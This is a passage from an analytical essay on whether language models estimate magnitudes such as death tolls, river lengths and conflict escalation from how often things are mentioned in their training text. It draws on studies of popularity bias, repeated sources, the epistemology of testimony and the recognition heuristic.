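Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, but the discussion hypothesis is about mentions in the training text. Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions in the Olmo corpus and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation was 0.76 across all entities but only 0.41 among the most-mentioned ones, which most closely match the items in the comparison test. Within that group, the correlation ranged from 0.70 for places to 0.16 for works of art.

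*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) also checks page views, but compares them with the probability a model gives an entity's name without a surrounding question, rather than with counts of mentions. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore a usable but noisy substitute for mentions, so the true effect of mentions on these comparisons could be larger than the risk ratios for popularity suggest.

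The researchers started with the most popular items of each type, so few of the rivers or cities are as little discussed as disease A. The test compares famous things with fairly famous ones, and models could do worse on a disease that hardly anyone writes about.

River lengths are also easier to learn than death tolls. They change little, reference works state them routinely, and newspapers have no reason to cover a river more or less because of its length. A result about rivers may not hold for problems whose figures are disputed and whose coverage depends on drama or politics.

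No published work appears to have repeated this test on the frontier models of 2026. Many of those models have far more than 32 billion parameters, and the trend with size across ten older models suggests that they would follow their own numbers more often, but this is a guess. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that models still lean towards well-known answers in multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is often less popular than the wrong ones.

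### How reliance on mentions develops in training

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether mentions cause a model's choices by training small models and varying how often the training text mentioned each country.

One of the questions was which of two countries has the larger area. The Olmo 2 training corpus mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, although Brazil is about 15 times as large. Across countries, however, the logarithms of area and of mentions have a correlation of 0.62, so a model could do better than chance by always choosing the country mentioned more often in its training data.

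At many points during training, the researchers fitted a regression to the model's choices. In the notation of the discussion hypothesis, it is

$$\log \frac{P_1}{P_2} = k + b \log \frac{M_1}{M_2} + c \log \frac{F_1}{F_2}$$

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the model chooses the first and the second country, *M* is a country's true area, and *F* is how often its name has appeared in the text the model has processed so far. The constant *k* accounts for any preference for the country named first or second in the question. This is the earlier equation for judgments applied to two items at once, and the constant *a* cancels because it is the same for both countries.

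The models had 163 million parameters, too few to learn countries' areas from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues therefore added sentences that state which of two countries is larger, and varied how much of the training text these sentences made up. When they made up 0.1% of the text, the models' choices at first depended most on how often each country was mentioned. The models then chose mostly by position, and after about 2,500 training steps the true areas began to affect their choices.

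The phase in which mentions dominated peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, whatever the share of added sentences. Afterwards, models trained with 0.01% or no added sentences kept choosing by position and never learned the areas, while those trained with 1% skipped the position phase and soon began to choose correctly.

The researchers then selected natural text that mentions all countries about equally often. The early effect of mentions became much weaker. It almost vanished when the added sentences also covered all countries equally, and the models learned the correct answers soonest in that case. Since the countries' areas had not changed, this is good evidence that unequal mentions cause models to favour the country mentioned more often.

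The effect also never disappeared completely. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more frequently mentioned one. If mentions only improved a model's memory, a pair with one common and one rare name should be equally hard whichever country is larger. But wider gaps in size between the countries in those more accurately judged pairs could explain the difference, as they could in the river test.

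Chan and colleagues also examined saved versions of Olmo 2 models, up to 32 billion parameters, from different points in their training on natural text. They found the same phases in the same order, although some were missing for some tasks and model sizes. Reliance on mentions could therefore be mostly a stage that ends once models have learned the answers. A large model may still be at an early stage for a subject if its corpus contains very little information about it, just as the small models never got beyond relying on position when they saw too few comparisons.

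This study seems to be the closest published work to the decisive experiment with invented diseases. The main difference is that the added sentences state which country is larger but never give an area, so the models could learn these comparisons without learning any magnitudes. The study tests mentions against known comparisons, and nobody appears to have published a training experiment that tests them against stated figures.

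*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports another experiment that changes the training text. The researchers trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences about people and institutions, and varied how often each person appeared with particular institutions. When the models then had to choose between two people, their preference shifted towards the one who had appeared more often with the relevant institution. This happened in all nine training runs, but the size of the effect varied greatly, with an average slope of 0.054 for a Llama model and 0.531 for a Ministral model.

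The total number of sentences about each person stayed the same, so the experiment shows the effect of how often two things appear together, which is closer to word association than to volume of discussion. The result still makes it more plausible that frequency of exposure can affect a large model's choices after pretraining.

### The older studies of colour

Before anyone tested models on magnitudes in this way, researchers had tested whether models reflect the colours text mentions for objects or the colours those objects actually have. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with counts of phrases such as "yellow banana" in books. The counts showed clear reporting bias, with "green banana" appearing more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

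They then tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were small even by the standards of the time. The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the counts in books and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. The researchers concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on much larger models and came to a different conclusion. These are some of their results:

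| Model | Examples in the prompt | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in books, no model | – | 36% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 5 | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 0 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 5 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Largest PaLM | 0 | 43% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Largest PaLM | 5 | 65% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models agreed more with people than with the counts. Their advantage over the counts was greatest for objects with one typical colour, which writers have the least reason to mention. The largest GPT-3 model got 82% of these objects right, compared with 44% for the counts.

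Without the examples, both of the largest models still agreed more with the books than with people, so size alone didn't remove the influence of reporting bias. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 500 other objects, so it must already have learned much of what it needed. As with written reasoning and river lengths, the way the researchers asked the question affected how much of that knowledge the model used in its answer.

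Colour is only a partial analogy for magnitude. Text that often mentions green bananas gives a model evidence for the wrong colour, but text that often mentions disease B may give it no evidence about the disease's death toll. Google Books is also not the text these models were trained on. The studies are best read as a warning against assuming that a large model will behave like a small one.

### Forecasts for wars with little coverage

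Nobody appears to have published a version of the 1978 study of causes of death that takes estimates from language models and compares the errors with how much coverage each cause gets. In the nearest work on a serious social problem, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked whether models do worse at forecasting armed conflicts that get little attention.

Nemkova first measured the coverage rate of 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. A coverage rate is the number of mentions per unit of magnitude, here the number of English-language news articles per recorded event of political violence or protest. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 224 times as many. Ukraine had the most articles, about 1.1 million, but its rate was only 4.2 because it also had 266,664 events.

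Poland and Belarus rank among the most heavily covered countries partly because they had hardly any armed conflict, so even modest coverage gives them a high rate. But coverage rates differ enormously even among countries with substantial fighting. The event records are probably less complete for countries where reporters have little access, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

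Nemkova then gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked them to forecast whether deaths from armed conflict would rise above 130% of their recent level. The main results cover 660 cases, 30 for each country. The table groups these cases by coverage rate. The numbers of "yes" forecasts are calculated from the error rates Nemkova reports.

| Articles per event | Cases | Actual escalations | Llama forecasts of escalation | GPT-4o forecasts of escalation |
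|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 210 | 53 (25%) | 210 (100%) | 145 (69%) |
| 2 to 10 | 330 | 74 (22%) | 211 (64%) | 128 (39%) |
| More than 10 | 120 | 5 (4%) | 35 (29%) | 0 (0%) |

Llama forecast escalation in every case from the seven least-covered countries, and GPT-4o never forecast it in the four most-covered ones. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting events, and that people in neglected wars get a qualitatively worse service as a result.

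The first part of that conclusion seems right. But a model given only the country and the dates has little other information to use, especially for months after its training ended. Its best option is to rely on how often violence escalates in that country, which would produce similar answers month after month. Nemkova compares the models with a simple statistical formula that did better overall, but the formula, unlike the models, received data on deaths and violent events from the preceding 30 days.

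Differences in how often violence escalated can also explain the pattern across countries. Violence escalated in 25% of cases in the least-covered group and 4% in the most-covered group, so a forecaster should expect more escalation in the first. GPT-4o missed all five escalations in the most-covered countries but was right in the other 115 cases. Llama's forecasts are harder to defend, because in one set of 210 cases it predicted escalation every time and was wrong in 157.

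These results don't match what the discussion hypothesis predicts. If more discussion made a conflict seem larger or more dangerous, the models should have forecast more escalation in heavily covered countries than the true rates justify, but they did roughly the opposite. Between the least-covered group and the middle group, forecasts of escalation fell by more than a third, while the true rate hardly changed.

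Llama's answers also don't follow coverage closely in either direction. It forecast escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, which has the highest coverage rate, and in all 30 for Ukraine, which has the most articles. It never did so for Poland or Belarus. A model that simply associated some countries with war would make similar forecasts. English-language text about South Sudan may be mostly about fighting, whereas text about Poland covers many other subjects. If so, the models could have responded to the share of a country's coverage that concerns war rather than the total amount of coverage.

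The task is also a poor measure of magnitude. An escalation is a rise compared with a country's own recent past, so a war that continues at the same level counts as "no", however deadly it is. A model could give the exact number of people who die in Myanmar each month and still fail to predict whether that number is about to rise.

Nemkova also tried giving the models the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months, which seemed to make them worse in the least-covered countries. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" forecasts that are right with the share of escalations caught, fell from 0.32 to 0.17. But F1 doesn't count correct "no" forecasts. With the extra data, GPT-4o predicted escalation in about 43 of the 210 cases instead of 145, and the share of all its forecasts that were right rose from 36% to 62%. It also caught only 8 of the 53 escalations,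 down from 32. Someone running an early-warning system might therefore still prefer the forecasts made without the extra data, depending on how much harm a false alarm does.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), seems to show more clearly a model failing to use its own numbers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast the coming month in five countries both by naming a trend, such as "escalate" or "stable conflict", and by estimating the number of deaths, which they converted into a trend. For Somalia, the trend GPT-4 named was right 17% of the time, while the trend implied by its death estimate was right 83% of the time. For Ethiopia, the figures were 27% and 73%.

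GPT-4 contradicted its own numbers, but unlike the good numbers that the smaller models ignored for rivers, these contained little information about how the wars were changing. The detailed scores for the converted estimates match those of a forecaster who gives the most common label every month. In Ethiopia, for example, the average share of cases caught across the four possible trends was exactly 25%, which is what someone gets by catching every case of one trend and none of the other three. The estimates of deaths were off by an average of 326 a month in Somalia and 447 in Ethiopia.

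## When repeated statements count as more evidence

If a hundred articles say that disease B kills 5,000 people a year, the repetition can rightly make a reader more confident in that figure, but it gives no reason to raise it. A reader might still take the number of articles as a sign of B's size, but that is an inference from how much people write about B, whatever figure they give.

For a small hazard such as B, more evidence can even lower an estimate, because the estimate is then pulled less towards the typical toll, which is higher. But the articles may not provide independent evidence. A hundred articles could report a hundred studies, or they could all repeat one press release. Philosophers who study testimony ask a similar question about how much the number of experts on each side of a dispute should influence what a layperson believes.

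### Followers who repeat an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, a listener has no more reason to believe him. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no more evidence than hearing it from one if all four uncritically repeat the same story.

Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. When someone reports that a claim *H* is true, a listener should multiply the odds of *H* by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing that report if *H* is true divided by the probability of hearing it if *H* is false. If *X* and *Y* stand for two people's reports that *H* is true, the listener should multiply the odds by

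$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction measures how much evidence the second person adds. A blind follower agrees with the first person whether or not *H* is true, so both probabilities in that fraction are 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who repeats 80% of what the first person says, whether it is true or false, also adds nothing, because both probabilities are 0.8 and the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

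Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the odds start out even. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which makes the claim 99.6% likely to be true. Five copies of one report multiply the odds by 3, which makes it 75% likely.

A follower who believes exactly what the guru believes is right as often as the guru, so checking each follower's record wouldn't reveal the problem. A listener could find all thousand followers reliable and still have only one person's evidence.

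Goldman accepts that agreement from more people adds evidence when they reach their beliefs at least partly on their own, for example by running separate experiments or by checking another person's reasoning for mistakes before agreeing. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) describes a case in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. If Beth is right five times out of six, the odds on her answer are 5 to 1. Chad is twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, his agreement would have raised the odds to 25 to 1.

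### Choosing whom to copy

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) holds that dependent opinions can sometimes add support, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. According to Alexandra's (2014) review of his later book, *What to Believe Now*, Coady argues that climate scientists are good at judging which of their colleagues know what they are talking about. If most of them accept one group's findings and reject another's, that is therefore a reason to trust the first group, even if few checked the findings themselves.

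Jennifer Lackey made a similar point in 2013, in an argument that Barnett describes and answers. If Chad copies Beth because he judges her to be good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, because Chad uses his own judgment when he relies on Beth.

Coady and Lackey are right that careful copying adds some evidence, but it can't add very much. Suppose a health agency says that disease A kills more people than disease B. A reader thinks the agency is equally likely to be a good one, which answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, or a bad one, which only guesses. The claim is then 70% likely to be true. A journalist who repeats claims from 80% of good agencies and 20% of bad ones now repeats this one, which raises the probability to 82%. If a second journalist, who vets agencies independently and equally well, also repeats it, the probability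 rises to 88%.

Careful citations by journalists can only show that the agency is a good one, so no number of them can raise the probability of its claim above 90%. If two agencies already known to be good reached the same answer independently, the claim would be about 99% likely, so a second good study is stronger evidence than even a million careful citations of the first.

Goldman's formula already counts this kind of copying as evidence. A good agency is more likely to be right and more likely to be repeated, so from the reader's point of view a journalist is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how carefully real people choose whom to copy. Barnett adds that the useful evidence is the vetting, not the copying. If we knew that Chad had judged Beth reliable but then missed the exam because he was ill, we would have just as much reason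 to trust her answer as if he had copied it.

Lackey goes further and rejects the general principle that a completely dependent belief adds no support, at least among epistemic peers, who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question. She agrees that Chad's answer adds no support if he copies Beth blindly. But she explains this without a principle about dependence, by arguing that blind copying is irrational and so Chad isn't Beth's peer.

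Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. If they all say the chicken is male, it is 90% likely to be male, the same as if only one of them had looked. The other answers add no evidence because anyone who knew one answer could have predicted the rest.

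Two agencies that never read each other's work might still use the same incomplete death register or the same statistical model, and their death tolls would then agree even if both were wrong. *Value of independence between experts* (2024) makes the related argument that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis. An estimate from death certificates and another from interviews with families would therefore usually be better evidence together than two estimates from certificates.

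Reports can be copies even if they don't match exactly. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, then writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six and copies her answer otherwise. He is right more often than not, but his answer gives no further evidence to anyone who has seen hers. Similarly, articles that put B's toll at 4,900, 5,000 and 5,100 might look like three studies that roughly agree when they are careless copies of one study.

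### Whether repetition filters out false claims

Coady also defends rumours. People are less likely to pass on a story they find implausible, so he argues that a widely spread rumour has usually survived many people's judgment. Alexandra objects that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. In medieval Europe, false stories that Jews murdered Christian children spread easily among people who already hated Jews. But he also cites research that found that workplace rumours were mostly accurate and became more accurate as they spread. Colleagues usually care whether these rumours are true, some of them know the facts, and people remember who misled them.

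Few of those conditions hold for a death toll that passes from one website to another. Most writers can't check the number and face few consequences for getting it wrong. They may also be more willing to repeat a high figure for something that already seems dangerous, so exaggerated figures could be repeated more often than accurate ones.

Even careful people can add no information. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people see what others decided before them and reasonably follow the majority, even when their own evidence points the other way. Once they do, others can no longer infer their evidence from their choices. If the first few newspapers to cover a disease all give the same figure, an editor with a conflicting report may sensibly assume that the report is wrong and print the usual number.

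### How much a hundred reports are worth

Goldman's ratio suits a claim that is either true or false, but reports of a death toll can be nearly right, and their errors can be partly shared. Suppose *n* reports are equally accurate, each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average report is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

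With fully independent reports, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*. We can therefore ask how many independent reports would give an average as accurate as the one we have. This is the effective number of reports:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 10 reports | 100 reports | 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
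| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reports and a hundred thousand reports are each worth about two independent ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 across A's 1,000 mentions and 0.5 across B's 100,000 mentions, A's figure has about five times as much evidence behind it as B's, although writers mention B a hundred times as often.

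The formula applies to a plain average. A reader who knows which articles copied which can get a more accurate estimate by counting each original once. For death tolls, *r* is hard to measure because that requires knowing the errors, and therefore the true tolls.

The effective number also determines how far an estimate should shrink. If the errors in a single report vary as much as the true tolls in its class do, both on a log scale, the weight on the reports should be

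$$w = \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n_{\text{eff}}+1}$$

If the typical toll is again 50,000, one report that B kills 5,000 people gets half the weight, so the estimate is about 15,800. Two effective reports lower it to about 10,800, and ten lower it to about 6,200. A reader who mistook 100,000 copies for independent reports would estimate almost exactly 5,000 and be overconfident, but would not overestimate B.

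### Repetition in a prompt

People often fail to discount copies of a statement. In the illusory truth effect, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977, people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that knowing the right answer doesn't protect people from this effect. Begg and colleagues found in 1992 that repetition could outweigh the credibility of the source.

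Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, looked for something similar in 13 openly available models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or organisation, so the model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added an invented source to each table.

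All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This resembles the selective trust that Coady describes, although a large following is weak evidence of accuracy.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and varied how often the users' version appeared. This table shows how far the models' preferences shifted on average, in percentage points, from when one user's table appeared once:

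| | Users' table appears once | Users' table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two users who agree | 6.2 | 33.9 |

A second user is another source, though perhaps not an independent one, but a second copy of the same user's table adds no evidence. A reader who counted sources would therefore respond to the second user and ignore the second copy. The models did almost the opposite. Naming a second user without repeating the table shifted their preferences by 6.2 points, and they still preferred the government's version. Repeating the table without naming a second user shifted their preferences by 30.0 points, enough for all 13 models to prefer the social media version.

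Both changes together produced a shift of 33.9 points, only about 4 more than repetition alone. An experiment whose only comparison was between one user and two users in separate tables would have shown a large shift, and researchers might have concluded that models follow the majority.

Repetition had an even stronger effect when none of the tables had a source. This effect is easier to justify than the one for copies with the same username, because two identical tables without sources could have come from different people.

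Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore their original ranking of sources. The warning about publicity in the 1978 study of causes of death also hadn't improved people's answers. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with a repeated table as it had given without one, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government agency was compared with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, even though the training had used only newspapers and named individuals as sources.

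The models had to choose an answer without reasoning in writing first. Written reasoning made the effects of popularity negligible in the larger models that Lehmann and colleagues retested, so current models might do better if allowed to use it. The experiment also concerns text in a prompt, where a model can process both copies together and could in principle detect that they match. During training, a model may process two copies of a sentence thousands of steps apart, and the training procedure doesn't compare them.

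### Repetition in training

Suppose that after the words "Disease A kills about", 60% of the passages in a corpus continue with "50,000" and 40% with "500,000". If a model gives "50,000" a probability of *p* and "500,000" the rest, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so training pushes the model to match the frequencies in the text. The penalty is the same whether the 60% come from many separate studies or from one study that many people copied.

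A model can still learn that some kinds of text are more accurate than others. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a model infers from the context whether a truthful kind of writer is likely to have produced the text, rather than repeating the most frequent statement. If medical journals mostly give 500,000 and gossip sites mostly give 50,000, a model can match the frequencies in each setting and so give different answers.

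Researchers trained Alpaca, an early model, further on true answers to questions that many people get wrong, then tested it on unrelated ones. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automated judge. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Training on ordinary questions didn't help, so the model seems to have learned to answer like a more reliable writer. But it may have learned something shallower, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. It's also hard to tell from a question about A's death toll which kind of writer should answer it.

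Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct statements when false ones are just as common. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

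A model that only matches frequencies should give the correct solution 50% of the probability. If it spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors, each error gets only 5%, and researchers can easily mistake the gap for a preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that could have appeared.

By this measure, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions when the errors were random, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. Comparing correct solutions only with the particular error in the text would have given 77.6%, exaggerating the preference about threefold. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in the main experiment.

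When a single false rule produced the errors, the preference disappeared. Correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, where the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct version 55.6%. Krestnikov doesn't know why.

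Frequency also had a strong effect when the errors were consistent. When false solutions made up 60% of the text, a model preferred them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred them in 90%. Random errors had a much smaller effect. With four different errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the text.

The title refers to the idea that models favour truth because a consistent set of facts is easier to compress than scattered errors. Krestnikov now treats this idea only as motivation, because his two attempts to confirm it turned out to measure something else.

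### A wrong figure that many writers copy

Suppose three independent studies find that disease A kills 500,000 people a year. A press release mistakenly says 50,000, and four articles repeat it. Suppose also that both figures seemed equally likely at the start, and that each independent source favours the figure it gives by a likelihood ratio of 3.

| How the reader weighs the statements | Odds of 500,000 against 50,000 |
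|---|---|
| Counts each original source once | 9 to 1 |
| Treats every statement as independent | 1 to 9 |
| Matches the frequencies in the text | 3 to 5 |

A reader who treats the copies as independent reverses the odds and favours the wrong number. A model that matches frequencies also gives the wrong number a higher probability than the right one, but by a smaller margin.

If the press release and the four articles had each contained an independent error, they would probably have given five different wrong figures. The correct figure would then appear three times and each wrong one once, so a model's most probable answer would be 500,000. Independent errors are therefore less likely to mislead a model that can't detect copying than a copied error, which repeats the same wrong figure.

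The additional 9 points that Krestnikov found for correct solutions may not help with death tolls. Mathematical solutions follow rules that a model can learn from other problems, but a disease's name doesn't indicate its death toll. Other figures might help a little, because the tolls for separate countries should add up to the world total, but it is doubtful how much a model uses such checks.

Removing duplicates before training should reduce the damage from an error when websites reprint the same article. It won't remove the error if hundreds of journalists put it in their own words. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied wording helps a model learn to use a fact, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't do the same for a false claim. A widely paraphrased error could therefore be the hardest to filter out and among the easiest to learn.

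A copied mistake pushes a model's estimate in the direction of the mistake. Each new copy of "50,000" makes a model more likely to underestimate disease A, even though it adds to the volume of discussion. Copied mistakes would inflate estimates for much-discussed problems only if writers tend to repeat figures that are too high. That may well happen with dramatic hazards, but the error would then come from the stated figures the model learned, and a regression that controls for those figures would show no effect of mentions.

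## When the amount of discussion is a fair guide to size

The number of articles about a disease may be a clue to how many people it kills, even though copying a figure from one article to another adds no evidence that the figure is right. Journalists generally write more about big cities than small ones, and more about deadly earthquakes than mild ones. A reader with no figure could therefore sensibly use the amount of discussion to estimate size. The reliability of that estimate depends on how closely discussion follows size for the kind of thing being judged.

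### Judging a city by its name

In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) asked a small group of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although they knew much less about American cities. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

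Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the rule behind such answers the recognition heuristic. If someone recognises one of two things but not the other, they infer that the one they recognise is larger. The rule works only where people are more likely to have heard of larger things, and its answers can go out of date. In the 2020 census, San Antonio had 1.43 million people and San Diego 1.39 million, so a German who chose San Diego today because they had never heard of San Antonio would be wrong.

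To measure how good the rule is, take every pair in which a person recognises one item and not the other. If the rule gives the right answer for *R* of these pairs and the wrong answer for *W*, its recognition validity is

$$\alpha = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

A validity of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. For students in Chicago judging German cities, it was about 0.8.

Newspapers help explain why it was so high. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which ones they had heard of. They made the same comparison for American cities, using the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

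| Correlation between | German cities | American cities |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and population | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Articles and the share of people who recognise the city | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| The share who recognise the city and population | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Recognition tracked newspaper coverage more closely than population. Essen and Dortmund are large cities that get little coverage in Chicago, and fewer residents there had heard of them than their size would suggest.

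The count of articles was also a better guide to population than recognition was. A language model trained on trillions of tokens can rarely use the recognition heuristic in its original form, because the names of nearly all cities appear in its training data. But it can use how often each name appears, which contains more information than whether the name is familiar.

People can do worse at this task when they know more. Suppose a person recognises *n* of *N* cities, and has a probability *β* of choosing correctly between two cities that they recognise. Their expected score over all possible pairs is

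$$\frac{2n(N-n)}{N(N-1)}\,\alpha + \frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}\,\beta$$

The three terms cover pairs in which the person recognises one city, neither city, or both. If they recognise neither, they have to guess. With 100 cities, *α* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.6, someone who recognises half of the cities scores 68%, compared with 60% for someone who recognises them all. This advantage disappears if *β* is at least as high as *α*, so a person who has learned accurate populations would not score higher by recognising fewer cities.

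Goldstein and Gigerenzer also found that repeatedly seeing a city's name can lead people to judge it larger. They showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities in four weekly sessions, without giving any information about size. In the last session, some questions paired a city that a participant had seen only in the laboratory with an entirely new one. Participants chose the city they had seen before as the larger one 74% of the time. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, but with so few participants, that drop is only weak evidence.

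This experiment comes close to directly demonstrating the discussion hypothesis in people, since the mentions in the laboratory had no connection with population. But the participants knew nothing else about these cities, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had also had a census table.

### What critics dispute

Most criticism concerns a stronger claim, that people who recognise only one of two things ignore everything else they know. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested this by teaching 21 students in Chicago that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a major-league football team, and that a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 78% of pairs. The students then had to say which was larger, an unfamiliar city or a familiar one they had just learned had no team. They chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases.

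The students could have considered the football teams and still chosen the familiar city. From what they had learned, the unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, which on its own made it only about 56% likely to be the larger city. Recognition alone made the familiar city about 80% likely to be larger. Someone who combined both clues, treating them as independent, would still put the familiar city's chances at about 76% and choose it every time.

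Other experiments suggest that people do use what they know. Oppenheimer (2003) found that they often judged an invented city to be larger than a real one that they recognised but knew to be small. Richter and Späth (2006) concluded that recognition is one clue among several. In a later review, *The recognition heuristic*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein distinguish recognising a name from evaluating whether recognition is a useful guide in that case. This distinction makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute.

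The dispute is about how people think, and newspapers mention large cities more often whichever side is right. If the critics are right, people set familiarity aside when they have better information, and we should want a model to do the same.

### How much weight mentions deserve

A problem's volume of discussion equals its true magnitude multiplied by its coverage rate, the number of mentions per unit of magnitude. In logarithms,

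$$\log F = \log M + \log k$$

where *k* is the coverage rate. A reader who knew *k* could calculate *M* exactly. Usually the reader knows only that *k* varies from one problem to another, so an unusually high *F* could mean a large problem or a high coverage rate.

If *M* and *k* vary independently, the best estimate starts from the average problem in the class and adjusts for mentions:

$$\log \hat{M} = \overline{\log M} + w\,(\log F - \overline{\log F})$$

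$$w = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\log M)}{\operatorname{var}(\log M)+\operatorname{var}(\log k)}$$

The bars mark class averages, and "best" means with the smallest average squared error on the log scale. This is shrinkage again, with mentions as the information about the particular case.

Suppose log *M* has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of problems are within a factor of ten of the typical one. If log *k* has a standard deviation of 0.3, most coverage rates are within a factor of two of the typical rate, and *w* is 0.92. A problem with ten times the usual mentions gets an estimate 8.3 times the typical size, and the remaining error is about a factor of two. If log *k* also has a standard deviation of 1, *w* falls to 0.5. The same problem gets an estimate only 3.2 times the typical size, and the remaining error is about a factor of five.

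The cities resemble the second case. Under these assumptions, *w* equals the square of the correlation between log *M* and log *F*. If we treat the 0.70 for German cities as a correlation of logarithms, *w* is 0.49. Mentions are worth using there, but only with a heavy discount.

None of this holds if the coverage rate depends on size. Suppose *k* tends to fall as *M* rises, in proportion to *M* raised to the power −*d*, with some random variation. A problem ten times as large then gets 10¹⁻ᵈ times as many mentions on average. This table gives the best weight when log *M* has a standard deviation of 1 and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3.

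| *d* | Mentions of a problem ten times as large | Best weight on log *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times as many | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 1.47 |
| 1 | The same number | 0 |
| 1.5 | About a third as many | −1.47 |
| 2 | A tenth as many | −0.92 |

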